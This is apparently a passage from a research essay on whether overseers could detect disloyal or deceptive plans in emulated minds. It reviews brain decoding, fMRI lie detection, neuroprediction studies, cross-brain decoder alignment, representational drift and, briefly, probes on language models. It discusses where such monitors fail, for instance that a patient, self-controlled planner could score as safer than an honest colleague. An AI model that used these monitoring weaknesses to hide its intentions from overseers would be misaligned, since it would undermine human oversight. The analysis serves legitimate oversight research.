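Electrodes inside the brain provide a finer signal, which improves prediction. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded from patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy, and who pressed a button whenever they liked. From 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, the researchers could predict a single decision with over 80% accuracy, 0.7 seconds before the patients reported making it, without averaging over many presses. But predicting an imminent movement is much simpler than determining what someone plans to do next month.

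Implants for paralysed people have since moved beyond the motor areas. Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology places electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, which represents the goal of a movement as well as its details. Nature's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* describes a woman who played simple melodies on an on-screen keyboard by imagining the movements. The system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to play, and she felt as though the piano were playing itself. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* reports different timing in one paralysed person whose implant moved their real hand by stimulating the muscles. Spikes in the motor cortex largely coincided with the moment the person felt the intention to move.

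An overseer also needs to tell an action the clerk intends from one the clerk is merely watching or thinking about. *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions* addressed part of this problem with two paralysed participants, who either intended an action or watched a video of it. Each action involved lifting, sliding or rotating an object with the left or right hand in one of two directions. The researchers recorded between 326 and 532 units, each a neuron or a small group of neurons, in each brain area they analysed. They found that how the neurons encoded an action depended on the context. The design suits the overseer's problem because it holds the action constant and changes only the person's relation to it. The same comparison would be much harder to design for fraud, because the clerk would have to plan a theft in earnest on some occasions and only imagine it on others.

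*Ethical imperatives in the commercialization of brain-computer interfaces* reports that these systems have mostly succeeded at decoding basic movement intentions in controlled settings, and that they struggle to generalize beyond the task they learned. Read access to an emulated brain would not make the tasks less narrow.

*Neural activity in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Zangemeister, Grabenhorst and Schultz, 2020) describes the experiment that comes closest to studying a plan in Bratman's sense. People made several choices in a row to save up a reward. Before each sequence, they rated how willing they were to save, and an fMRI signal low in the front of the brain rose and fell with the rating. So the brain carries information about an intention that takes several steps to fulfil. But the label for the intention was the person's own rating, which an overseer can't rely on when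 the person may be disloyal. The alternative is to label the intention by what the person later does. For a plan to act in a month, that would give one label a month, and a clerk who dropped the plan in the second week would get the same label as one who never had it.

### Lying on instruction

If the overseer cannot read a plan, it might be enough to ask about it and check whether the answer is honest. In most research on brain-based lie detection, experimenters tell people to answer some questions truthfully and others falsely, then compare the brain activity. Lying usually produces more activity in frontal and parietal areas involved in attention and self-control.

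Laboratory results can be impressive. In a 2005 experiment, Andrew Kozel and colleagues had people "steal" either a ring or a watch and then deny having taken either, with the promise of extra money if they fooled the researchers. The researchers used 30 people to choose which brain regions to examine, then tested the method on 31 others. It identified the right object for 90% of the new people, compared with 50% by chance. Using new people made this a better test than many in the field. However, the method only had to choose which of two denials was the lie, and the researchers knew in advance that one of them was.

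Kozel's group removed that advantage in 2009. Some participants carried out a staged act of sabotage and others did not, and everyone denied it. The test flagged all 9 saboteurs but also 10 of the 15 innocent people, a false alarm rate of 67% on a very small sample. If 1% of a workforce were disloyal, fewer than 2% of the people such a test flagged would be disloyal.

People who lie on instruction aren't really deceiving the experimenter, who asked for the lie and expects it. Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton (2009) found a way to let people lie of their own accord. Their 35 volunteers predicted coin tosses for money, and on some rounds they reported afterwards whether they had been right, so they could cheat. Those who claimed to be right implausibly often were almost certainly cheating, though nobody could say on which toss. The cheats showed extra activity in control regions of the brain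 when they claimed to have won, but also when they admitted to having lost. Honest people showed no such extra activity when they passed up the chance to cheat. The signal seems to have reflected the effort of dealing with temptation, so it may help distinguish honest people from cheats, but it does not identify a particular lie.

Memory and salience can mislead a decoder in the same way. In an early study by Daniel Langleben and colleagues (2002), people denied holding a playing card that the researchers had given them. Because they had been carrying that card, extra brain activity when they lied about it might have meant only that they recognized it or that it stood out. The clerk's brain might react strongly to a question about the missing money because the clerk took it, or because the clerk discovered the loss and has worried about it ever since.

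Sangil Lee, Ming Hsu and colleagues (2024) scanned people playing a game in which they could benefit from misleading another player, and trained a decoder to predict deception from the scans. The decoder also predicted what people did in a control task that involved no deception, which means much of its success came from something else. The researchers then retrained it to predict deception while performing at chance on the control task, and it could still predict deception to some extent. This is the most encouraging result in the field, but the method removes only the confounds that researchers have thought to design a control task for.

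All these accuracies come from volunteers, and they fall when the person being tested does not cooperate.

With read access to every neuron, a decoder might distinguish effort from deceit, which are hard to tell apart with fMRI. It would still need examples of real lies, meaning statements that the clerk freely made, believed to be false and hoped the overseer would accept. The input log could show that a statement about past events was false, but not that it was a lie, because the clerk may have forgotten what happened.

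A more promising approach would be to decode what the clerk believes and compare it with what the clerk says, rather than look for a signature of lying. Jesse Rissman and colleagues (2010) showed people faces, some of which they had studied about an hour earlier. The researchers could tell quite well from brain activity whether a person felt that a face was familiar, but could tell very little about whether the person had really seen it. That fails an investigator who wants to know what happened, but the feeling of familiarity is the right thing to measure for an overseer who wants to know whether the clerk is sincere. However, beliefs about faces are far simpler than beliefs about one's own plans, for which the overseer again has no reliable labels.

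### In court

The leading American case is United States v. Semrau. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, was accused of defrauding government health insurance programmes. To show that he had acted in good faith, he hired Steven Laken of Cephos, which sold fMRI lie detection. One scan indicated that Semrau was truthful about his billing. A second, on another part of the charges, indicated deception. Laken attributed this to tiredness and repeated the second scan with shorter questions, and this time the result indicated that Semrau was truthful.

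The trial court excluded the evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2012. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, where test subjects lie about staged thefts and don't risk prison. Semrau was 63, older than the people in the studies. The prosecution had not known about the tests beforehand, so he could have kept a bad result secret and risked nothing by taking them. Laken also conceded that he could not say whether Semrau had been truthful on any particular question, only that he had been truthful overall.

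An overseer of emulations could easily repeat the mistake made with the third scan. Testing takes little effort when the subject is a program, and someone who wants to deploy the clerk can keep finding reasons to discard a bad result. Fixing the questions and the number of tests in advance would prevent this.

Other courts have objected on different grounds. In Wilson v. Corestaff (2010), a New York judge refused to admit an fMRI test of a witness because deciding whom to believe is the jury's job. In India, by contrast, a Pune court convicted Aditi Sharma of murder in 2008, relying partly on an EEG test that supposedly showed she remembered committing the crime. Two years later, in Selvi v. State of Karnataka, the country's Supreme Court ruled that compulsory brain tests violate the right against self-incrimination. The Indian rule protects people by requiring their consent, but an overseer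 with read access to an emulated brain would not technically need it.

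## Predicting violence and reoffending from brain measures

An overseer who cannot read the payments clerk's plans might still forecast what the clerk will do. Researchers have tried to forecast prisoners' behaviour from brain measures without decoding their thoughts. They call this neuroprediction, which *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* defines as the use of brain structure or activity to predict behaviour, the course of an illness or the results of treatment.

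In a typical study, researchers scan prisoners before their release and then follow them for years through arrest or conviction records. They fit a model that weights each measure so that the people who reoffended tend to get higher scores. Because a model can fit the noise in its own data, a fair test needs people whose data were not used to fit it, ideally from a separate study. An easier substitute is cross-validation, in which researchers split one group into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing.

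### A reaction test in two prisons

*Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, 2013) was the first study to predict rearrest from fMRI. The participants were 96 men, aged 20 to 52, in two New Mexico state prisons. Each man lay in a mobile scanner while letters appeared on a screen for a quarter of a second at a time. He had to press a button when he saw an X but not when he saw a K. Since 84% of the letters were Xs, pressing became a habit, and the men wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the Ks.

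The researchers measured how much more active the anterior cingulate cortex was during these mistakes than during correct presses. This region, near the front of the brain between the two hemispheres, helps people notice errors and adjust what they do next. They had chosen the exact spot beforehand, using scans of 102 people who were not offenders. Choosing it in advance was good practice because searching the whole brain would probably have turned up some spot that matched the arrest records by chance.

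They tracked the men for up to four years after release, and just under three on average. Police rearrested 51 of them, or 53%. Among the half with lower activity in the cingulate, 60% were rearrested, compared with 46% of the other half.

To allow for other risk factors, and for men whom police had not rearrested by the end of the study, the researchers used a Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈)

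Here h(t) is the rate at which men who have avoided arrest until time t are then arrested, and h₀(t) is that rate for a man with average scores. The eight predictors x included age, drug and alcohol problems, scores on a psychopathy checklist, mistakes on the button task, and cingulate activity. The coefficient b for cingulate activity was −0.68, so a man who scored one unit lower than another on this measure, but was otherwise similar, had about twice the rate of rearrest (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.9). With cingulate activity as the only predictor, the ratio was 1.4. It was 2.4 for non-violent crimes with the other predictors included.

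The doubled rate would have helped an overseer predict rearrests only slightly. An overseer who flagged every man in the half with lower activity would have caught 29 of the 51 men who were later rearrested, and wrongly flagged 19 of the other 45. The overseer would have been right about 57% of the men, compared with 53% for someone who predicted that all of them would be rearrested. Aharoni and colleagues doubted that brain measures alone could ever outperform existing risk assessments, though they thought a combination might do better than either.

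### The test on new prisoners

In 2014 the same research group reanalysed its data. According to Allen's 2021 doctoral dissertation, *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, the model's AUC was just over 0.75 with cingulate activity and about 0.68 without it. But both figures come from testing the model on the men whose data were used to build it. Steele, Claus and colleagues (2015) added EEG recordings in *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* and also predicted rearrest, but their 45 participants came from the same group of men.

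Allen then tested the finding on 290 other men and 248 women from the same research programme, using the same task and measuring the same spot in the brain. In the men, cingulate activity did not significantly improve predictions of felony rearrest within four years, whether for violent crimes, non-violent crimes or all felonies. A marginal link with violent crime appeared only over a longer follow-up. The failure for non-violent crime is the most damaging to the original finding, because the original effect had been largest there and the new analysis included 183 men, nearly twice as many as the first study.

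*Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women* (Allen, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) reported the results for women. Higher cingulate activity predicted more rearrests for non-violent felonies, the opposite of the pattern in men. Each additional unit of activity was associated with a rearrest rate about 40% higher. Adding cingulate activity to the model increased the AUC only slightly, from 0.683 to 0.701, and that model was fitted to the women's own data. Applying the men's rule, that low activity means high risk, would have made the predictions worse.

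The researchers considered whether anxiety might explain the reversal, since the scanner could be more stressful for women, but cingulate activity was not associated with measured anxiety. Traits of borderline personality disorder were associated with higher activity but could not explain the result on their own. The researchers also cite a study of young men that did not find the original effect. If what a measure predicts can reverse between men and women in the same state's prisons, an overseer has little basis for guessing what it would predict in an emulation, especially one that engineers have altered.

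### Brain age, blood flow and injury

Young people reoffend more than older people, and brains age at different speeds. In *Age of gray matters*, Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues (2018) asked whether the apparent age of a prisoner's brain would predict rearrest better than his actual age. They scanned 1,332 male offenders, aged 12 to 65, and identified patterns in the volume and density of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells. Nineteen patterns of volume accounted for 68% of the variation in age, and nineteen patterns of density for 71%. In a separate group of 93 men, whose scans were not used to build the model, the same patterns accounted for 59% and 67%.

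The test of rearrest prediction was much weaker. The 93 men were the 2013 participants, minus three whose scans were blurred by movement. Kiehl and colleagues chose the seven of the 38 patterns that best separated the rearrested men from the rest, then used them to predict rearrest in the same men. The two volume patterns explained 12.5% of the variation and the five density patterns 17%, compared with 3.2% for actual age. Some of this advantage must come from choosing the patterns after seeing who was rearrested. The study doesn't report an AUC, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

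*Prediction of recidivism in a long-term follow-up of forensic psychiatric patients* (Delfin, Krona and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest improvement from brain data. The study followed 44 people in Sweden whom courts had sent to psychiatric care after a crime. Doctors had injected each patient with a radioactive tracer that collects in brain cells in proportion to blood flow, then used a scanner to measure the tracer in eight large brain regions. Over an average of ten years, courts convicted 16 of them of new crimes.

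The researchers used a random forest, a set of 10,000 decision trees that vote on each patient. Each tree was trained on a random sample of about two-thirds of the patients and voted only on the rest. This gives some protection against overfitting, but the researchers had no separate group to test. With conventional risk factors, such as age and psychiatric diagnosis, the AUC was 0.69. Adding blood flow raised it to 0.81 and increased the number of patients classified correctly from 28 to 36. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been right for 28 patients. The most useful measure was blood flow in the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. Blood flow in the frontal lobes made no apparent difference, although earlier research had often linked reduced frontal function to antisocial behaviour. Delfin and colleagues advise against firm conclusions until someone repeats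 the result in a larger sample.

Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence, because the person's behaviour can be compared before and after it. Aharoni and colleagues note that damage to the cingulate can make people disinhibited, apathetic and aggressive, which some doctors have called acquired psychopathic personality. Kiehl and colleagues describe a patient who was outgoing and empathic until part of the temporal lobe wasted away, then became neurotic and lacked empathy. They add that psychopathy seems to involve impairment of the uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of white matter (the brain's long-distance wiring) that connects the temporal and frontal lobes. Such cases suggest that damage in these places can change a person's character, but they don't show how many people with similar damage never commit a crime. An overseer would need to know that before treating the damage as a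 warning.

### What brain data add to a criminal record

Other information that helps predict reoffending is much cheaper to collect than brain measures. According to Allen, predictions based on clinical interviews are little better than chance, but the most common structured assessments reach accuracies of 63% to 74% at best. These assessments combine facts such as age and criminal history with factors that can change, such as drug use and social support. Age alone is very informative. Over eight years, police in the United States rearrested 67.6% of offenders released at 21 or younger, compared with 13.4% of those released at 65 or older.

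| Study | People | Outcome | AUC without brain data | AUC with brain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 reanalysis, described by Allen | The men from the 2013 study | Rearrest | About 0.68 | Just over 0.75 |
| Allen, adding brain connections at rest | 91 of the same men | Non-violent rearrest within six months | 0.682 | 0.748 |
| Delfin and colleagues | 44 psychiatric patients | Any new conviction, over about ten years | 0.69 | 0.81 |
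| Allen and colleagues | 248 women | Non-violent felony rearrest | 0.683 | 0.701 |

The gain is smallest in the sample with the most participants and largest in the one with the fewest. We would expect this pattern if much of the gain came from overfitting, but four results are too few to prove that it did, especially since two of them share participants.

*Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, a recent review, puts the accuracy of current tools at 65–75% and reports that brain measures can raise it to as much as 82%. The upper figure matches the result from the 44 Swedish patients, so it should not be taken as typical. The review also describes a study in which adding biological measures, such as the brain's response to errors, raised accuracy from 68–75% to 72–80%. Earlier convictions, long-term cannabis use and a tendency to react aggressively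 provided most of the predictive power in that study.

There is even less evidence for predicting violence in particular. Only 9 of the 96 men in the 2013 study were rearrested for a violent crime, too few to analyse separately. Among the 248 women, 29 had violent rearrests, which was also too few. *Predicting Violent Behavior* (2018) concluded that the usefulness of neuroscience for assessing the risk of violence "remains to be established", and the later test on new male prisoners failed. The acts that overseers most want to prevent are usually rare, so a model has few examples to learn from.

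### Why small samples mislead

Tools that use only records have been built on far larger samples than any that includes both brain scans and arrest records. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* lists one tool built on 27,772 offenders in Minnesota and another on 72,725 in Ontario.

Small studies exaggerate the links they find. Even if a brain measure has no connection with behaviour, a study of n people will tend to find a correlation of around 1/√n, positive or negative. For 96 people that is about 0.1, and researchers usually call a correlation statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.2. If the true correlation is 0.1, every study of 96 people that reports a significant link has either overstated it at least twofold or got its direction wrong. Studies that miss the link are less likely to be published, so the published evidence makes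 the link look stronger than it is.

The number of people needed to detect a correlation r is roughly

n ≈ ((z₁ + z₂) / r)²

where z₁ depends on how strict the test for significance is, and z₂ on how likely the study should be to succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 under the usual 5% threshold, a study needs (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01, or about 780 people. If the researchers search 1,000 brain regions, they need a much stricter threshold to keep out false positives. z₁ then rises to about 4.06, and the study needs about 2,400 people.

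This reasoning explains the title of a 2022 paper by Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. Brain-wide association studies (BWAS) look across the brain for features that vary with people's abilities, symptoms or behaviour. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that the problem is worst for studies that test each spot separately, and that a model combining signals from many regions may need far fewer people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that better design also helps.

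These replies are reasonable, but they do little to defend the prison research. The 2013 study chose one region in advance instead of searching the whole brain, and its result still did not replicate in a new group of men. The Swedish study did combine several regions, but its sample of 44 patients was too small to call moderate.

### No comparison group for an emulation

Read access to an emulated brain would remove measurement noise. Two fMRI scans of the same person often disagree (*Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*), and this noise hides real differences between people. If half the variation in a brain measure were noise, removing it would raise an observed correlation from 0.1 to about 0.14, and the example would need 1,200 people instead of 2,400. The emulation's logs could also be a better record of its conduct than arrests are,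 since many crimes never lead to an arrest.

But the overseer would still need many different people, and measuring in greater detail would raise the number again. Testing all 86 billion neurons separately, with the same noise removed, would take about 3,200 people, even if every neuron had an exact counterpart in every other brain. The calculation also assumes that good and bad conduct are both common. Half of the men in the 2013 study were rearrested, but a carefully chosen workforce might have one disloyal member in a hundred. At that rate, an overseer would have to follow emulations of about 5,100 different people to observe 51 cases of disloyalty, matching the 51 rearrests in the study.

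There would be no such group for the first emulations. Only one person, or a handful, might have been emulated, and a billion copies of one person would still be a sample of one. Comparing copies could reveal which experiences lead that person to steal, but not which features of a brain distinguish thieves from honest people, because the copies all began with the same brain.

An overseer could use data on ordinary humans instead. The overseer could average the emulation's activity over small cubes, estimate the blood flow it would cause, and feed the resulting imitation scan into a model fitted to prisoners. That would discard nearly all of the detail that makes an emulation worth inspecting, and the result could be no more reliable than the prison model. The comparison would also be strange, because everyone in the prison studies had already broken the law, while the person chosen for emulation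 would probably have a clean record. That record might well be a better guide than the imitation scan, as long as the emulation had not diverged from the person.

The available brain measures may not indicate the kind of disloyalty that an overseer fears. The button task tests whether people can stop themselves from acting on impulse. A clerk who plans a theft for a month, behaves normally and waits until the auditor is on leave needs excellent self-control. On this test, such a clerk could look safer than an honest but careless colleague.

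Conduct also depends on circumstances, and no released prisoner has been in an emulation's circumstances. The emulated clerk might know that its overseers can read its memory, that other copies of it are working elsewhere, and that the overseers will delete it on Friday. A model fitted to data on released prisoners in New Mexico has no examples of how anyone responds to knowing such things. Overseers could get some examples by testing copies in staged situations, but only in the situations they think to stage.

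## Why a decoder built for one brain fails on another

Neuroscientists usually train a new decoder for every person they study. An overseer who spent months building one for the payments clerk would want to use it on the next emulated employee, and on the same clerk a month later. Both are difficult, because different people's brains carry the same information in different patterns, and the patterns in one brain change over time.

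### What differs and what is shared

People's brains have much the same large-scale layout. In nearly everyone, faces and houses activate different parts of the ventral temporal cortex, a strip on the underside of the brain that helps people recognize what they see. Finer distinctions, such as the one between two kinds of monkey, depend on small-scale patterns whose arrangement differs from person to person.

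The borders of larger areas vary too. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* (Hermosillo, Moore and colleagues, 2024) maps brain networks, which are groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together. The atlas contains 53,273 maps of more than 9,900 people. The networks were in roughly the same places in everyone, but their shapes varied a great deal. In ten people with long scans, two maps of the same person were more alike than maps of different people. But even with the better of two mapping methods, the average similarity between maps of the same person was only 0.42, where 1 means identical, so some of the apparent variation between people is probably measurement noise.

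These individual patterns are distinctive enough to identify someone. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, analysed 3,333 scans of 835 people. They divided the cortex into 360 regions and measured the correlation in activity between each pair, which gave 64,620 numbers per scan. Either the 40 most distinctive numbers or 323 chosen at random were enough to match a scan to the right person almost every time. The patterns also last for at least a year. Jalbrzikowski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting accuracy in youths and adults*, found that they could identify 140 people about as well from scans 12 to 18 months apart as from scans on the same day.

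A brain fingerprint, which identifies a person but not their thoughts, indicates where a borrowed decoder is likely to fail. Byrge and Kennedy found the most distinctive connections in the frontoparietal network, which supports attention and control, and in the default network, which is active when people remember or imagine things. *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth* likewise reports that layouts vary most from person to person in association networks, which combine information from different senses and from memory. Haynes and colleagues decoded a choice between adding and subtracting from a region usually counted as part of the default network. So a decoder for intentions may be harder to move between people than one for pictures.

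### Moving a decoder without adjustment

The simplest way to share a decoder is anatomical alignment, in which software stretches each brain scan until it matches a standard brain. Researchers then train the decoder on some people and test it on another. *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) tested this with pictures, and *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* (Kilmarx, Oblak and colleagues, 2021) tested it with finger presses by 17 people. Both also used functional alignment, which matches brains by their responses instead of their shape.

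| What the decoder had to identify | Chance | Trained on the same person | Trained on others, anatomical alignment | Trained on others, functional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of seven kinds of face or object (Haxby and colleagues) | 14.3% | 63.2% | 44.6% | 63.9% |
| One of six animal species (Haxby and colleagues) | 16.7% | 68.9% | 37.4% | 68.0% |
| Which of four fingers pressed (Kilmarx and colleagues) | 25% | 94.7% | 46.0% | 88.8% |

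With anatomical alignment alone, decoders lost 38% of their above-chance accuracy for faces and objects, 60% for animals and 70% for fingers. This fits the idea that only coarse distinctions are in similar places in different brains. Stretching the scans did little harm in itself, since decoders trained and tested on the same person's stretched scans still identified 94.0% of finger presses. In *Brain-to-brain hyperclassification reveals action-specific motor mapping of observed actions in humans*, a decoder identified which of four actions someone was watching with only about 28% accuracy across people, barely above chance. Functional alignment raised this to 44–47%.

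### Rotating one brain onto another

The 2011 study introduced a form of functional alignment called hyperalignment. It treats the activity of 1,000 voxels at one moment as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. As someone watches a film, the point traces a path through this space. Two viewers' paths have a similar shape but point in different directions, because the same information is spread differently over their voxels. Hyperalignment looks for the rotation R that makes

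‖XR − M‖

as small as possible. X holds the new person's activity, with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel, and M holds the template, usually the average of other people's aligned activity. R can turn or reflect the patterns but cannot stretch them, so the distances between them stay the same.

Suppose each brain has only two voxels. In the template, a face produces the pattern (2, 0) and a house produces (0, 1), so a simple decoder classifies a pattern as a face if the first voxel is more active and as a house otherwise. In the new person, a face produces (1.2, 1.6) and a house produces (−0.8, 0.6), where a negative number means activity below average. The second voxel is more active in both patterns, so the decoder classifies both as houses.

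Rotating a pattern (x₁, x₂) by an angle θ gives (x₁cos θ + x₂sin θ, −x₁sin θ + x₂cos θ). The rotated patterns come closest to the template patterns (m₁, m₂) when a·cos θ + b·sin θ is largest. Here a is the sum of x₁m₁ + x₂m₂ over both pictures, and b is the sum of x₂m₁ − x₁m₂:

a = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3

b = 3.2 + 0.8 = 4

The best angle has tan θ = b/a = 4/3, so θ is about 53°, with a cosine of 0.6 and a sine of 0.8. The new person's face pattern becomes (0.72 + 1.28, −0.96 + 0.96), or (2, 0), and the house pattern becomes (0, 1). The old decoder now classifies both patterns correctly. With more voxels, a computer multiplies the two tables of data to get XᵀM, factors the result into UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition, and sets R = UVᵀ. *Through their eyes* uses a version that can also scale all of a person's patterns by the same factor.

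The rotation works perfectly in this example because the face and house patterns are equally far apart in both people, at √5 or about 2.24. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, argue that brains share such distances but that each brain realizes them in its own arrangement. Rotation can't correct a difference in the distances. If one clerk's brain treated the bank's money and the clerk's own money as nearly the same, no rotation would match its patterns to those of a clerk who kept the two apart.

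### The shared experience it needs

To find R, researchers need recordings of both brains responding to the same things. In a 2011 study, 21 people watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner. The researchers aligned the brains using half of the film. They then tried to identify which 18-second segment of the other half a viewer was watching by comparing that viewer's brain activity with the average of the other viewers' activity. They picked the right segment from more than 1,000 candidates 70.6% of the time, compared with 32.0% when they aligned the brains by anatomy.

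Aligning brains using only still images of faces and objects, instead of the film, reduced accuracy on the film segments from 65.8% to 17.6%. But the film didn't have to contain the things that the decoder would later identify. Removing every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird barely changed how well the decoder recognized animals. An overseer may therefore be able to align two clerks with ordinary films and then transfer a decoder for something the films don't show.

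Kilmarx and colleagues tested the limits of such inference by leaving fingers out of the alignment. With one finger left out, the decoder still identified presses of that finger 69.3% of the time. With two left out, it identified presses of those two 56.9% of the time. With only one finger left in, overall accuracy was 35.6%. A decoder for theft, transferred by aligning two clerks' brain activity during honest work, might therefore work less well on the new clerk, and the overseer could not measure the drop in accuracy without examples of that clerk planning a theft.

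Brains can also be aligned without a shared film. Connectivity hyperalignment matches regions by which other regions are active at the same time, so the two people can be doing different things or just resting. Haxby and colleagues (2020) report that it raised accuracy on film segments from 1.0% to 10.4%, compared with 13.7% for alignment by responses, in a test that used small patches of cortex and was harder than the 2011 one. An overseer could use this method on a clerk who refused to pay attention to a film. But no one has yet shown that alignment from resting scans works for a wide range of thoughts.

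### A language decoder for someone new

The language decoder that Tang and colleagues built in 2023 needed many hours of scans from each person. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) tried to transfer it between three people, treating each in turn as new and the other two as references. They trained the references' decoders on scans recorded during ten hours of stories. They scanned the new person for only 70 minutes, during either stories or silent films that the references had also heard or seen. They then fitted a linear model to predict the activity of each reference voxel from the new person's brain activity. With this model, they could convert the new person's later scans into the references' activity patterns and run the references' decoders on them.

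On a story new to everyone, the transferred decoders scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance when aligned with stories and 8.3 when aligned with silent films. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own scans scored 15.3. The transferred decoders reached a little over half that score with about an eighth of the new person's data, and they scored higher than decoders trained from scratch on the same amount.

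The full study appeared in February 2025. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives the example of a speaker who says she is a waitress at an ice cream parlour and doesn't want to stay one. The decoder, aligned only with silent films, produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed by a remark about taking orders. The transfer works without any language from the new person, which suggests that the brain represents some meanings the same way whether they arrive as words or pictures. Tang and Huth point out a privacy risk, because someone who agrees to watch cartoons in a scanner may not realize that the scans could help decode language. However, the person still had to cooperate during the alignment, and only three people took part.

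### Models trained on many people

Newer decoders build the alignment into a larger model, in which each person has a small set of adjustable numbers and everyone shares the rest. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) gives each person a matrix that converts their scans into a common space, on the grounds that matching anatomy is not enough for decoding meaning. *NeuroFusion* (2026) trained one image decoder on 13 people from three datasets, with about 72.5 hours of scanning and 42,584 different images. Adapting it to a dataset left out of training still required adjusting the alignment layer with data from that dataset.

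These models need far less data from each new person. *MindAligner* (2025) adapts an image decoder with one hour of scans, or 2.5% of the full dataset's data for one person. *A Multimodal Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Cross-Subject Prediction of Brain Responses* (2025), which predicts brain activity from films, freezes the shared part and fits the individual part with 12 to 96 minutes of data. *Duala* (2026) warns that methods that do without shared pictures can distort the boundaries between categories when they are applied to a new person.

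*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) concludes that researchers decoding speech should record more hours from each person before adding participants. That conclusion is based on eight people with 13.5 hours of data each, and it may not hold for much larger groups.

Two models were trained on much larger groups, but neither project tested whether its model could read a thought. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a general-purpose foundation model for fMRI analysis*, trained a model on scans of over 50,000 people and tested it on tasks such as diagnosing disorders. *Open-fMIND* (2026) used data from 9,662 people and predicted sex, age, diagnosis and cognitive ability. Its predictions of cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.415 with the real scores, but the same model with random weights reached 0.380, so training added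 little to those predictions.

### The same brain a month later

A decoder fitted to one brain can later stop working on that same brain. The neurons that respond to a place, a smell or a memory may change over days, even when the animal's behaviour and surroundings stay the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. The best-known examples are place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Yaniv Ziv and colleagues (2013) recorded mice that kept returning to a familiar track, and found that the sets of place cells on any two days overlapped by only 15% to 25%. Carl Schoonover and colleagues (2021) recorded from the part of the mouse cortex that processes smells, and found that a decoder trained on the first day performed close to chance 32 days later.

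Some neural activity drifts much less. According to *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, neurons in the visual cortex prefer lines at the same angle for weeks, and activity for learned movements is stable over many days. *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* notes that some place cells are also extremely stable.

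Researchers also disagree about how much of the apparent drift is real. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* argues that part of it comes from changes in the animal's behaviour. A mouse that runs less or is less alert on the second day will have different activity throughout its brain, even if each neuron still represents the same thing. The researchers found similar drift in many brain areas, including some that carried no reliable information about the pictures the mice saw.

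An experiment reported in October 2026 suggests that the brain at least partly controls drift in the hippocampus. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) suppressed a group of cells that send signals towards the place cells while mice repeatedly explored familiar virtual environments, and drift fell markedly. Drift also happened mostly at the transitions between episodes instead of building up steadily. It may therefore have a purpose, and *Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists two suggestions, helping the brain keep learning and marking when each experience happened.

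A decoder can keep working despite drift if the neurons' activity drifts in directions that the decoder ignores. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* describes recordings of mice over 32 days in enclosures of different shapes. The activity drifted at right angles to the changes that distinguished the contexts, so a decoder fitted at one time could still distinguish them weeks later.

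### Copies of an emulation

A decoder fitted to an emulation would also fit every exact copy, since the copies have the same neurons and weights. No two human brains are this alike, not even those of identical twins. As each copy worked and learned, the decoder would gradually become less accurate, and copies with different experiences would need different corrections. Nobody knows how fast accuracy would decline in a human brain, since most of the evidence on single neurons comes from mice. Errors in the emulation's learning rules could also speed up the decline. Deleting copies after a short time, as Shulman proposed, would help keep the decoder accurate.

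For a copy that has been running for months, the overseer would have to recalibrate the decoder with new labelled experience. At Binder's $40,000 an hour, showing the clerk 70 minutes of film would cost about $47,000. The overseer could save the clerk's current state, show the film to a temporary copy and then delete that copy, so the calibration wouldn't change the working clerk. If drift in people also clusters at transitions, recalibrating after a change of assignment would make sense.

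The activity that carries the clerk's intentions could drift differently from the activity that carries sights and sounds. If the decoder still recognized pictures but no longer recognized a plan to steal, a test with films would not detect the failure.

### Probes on a model's successors

An overseer of a language model has less trouble with drift. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so a probe fits every copy until the developer releases a new version. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes still work after such a change. He trained probes to recognize harmful requests in four base models, the versions that exist before a developer turns them into chatbots. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by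 a stronger AI.

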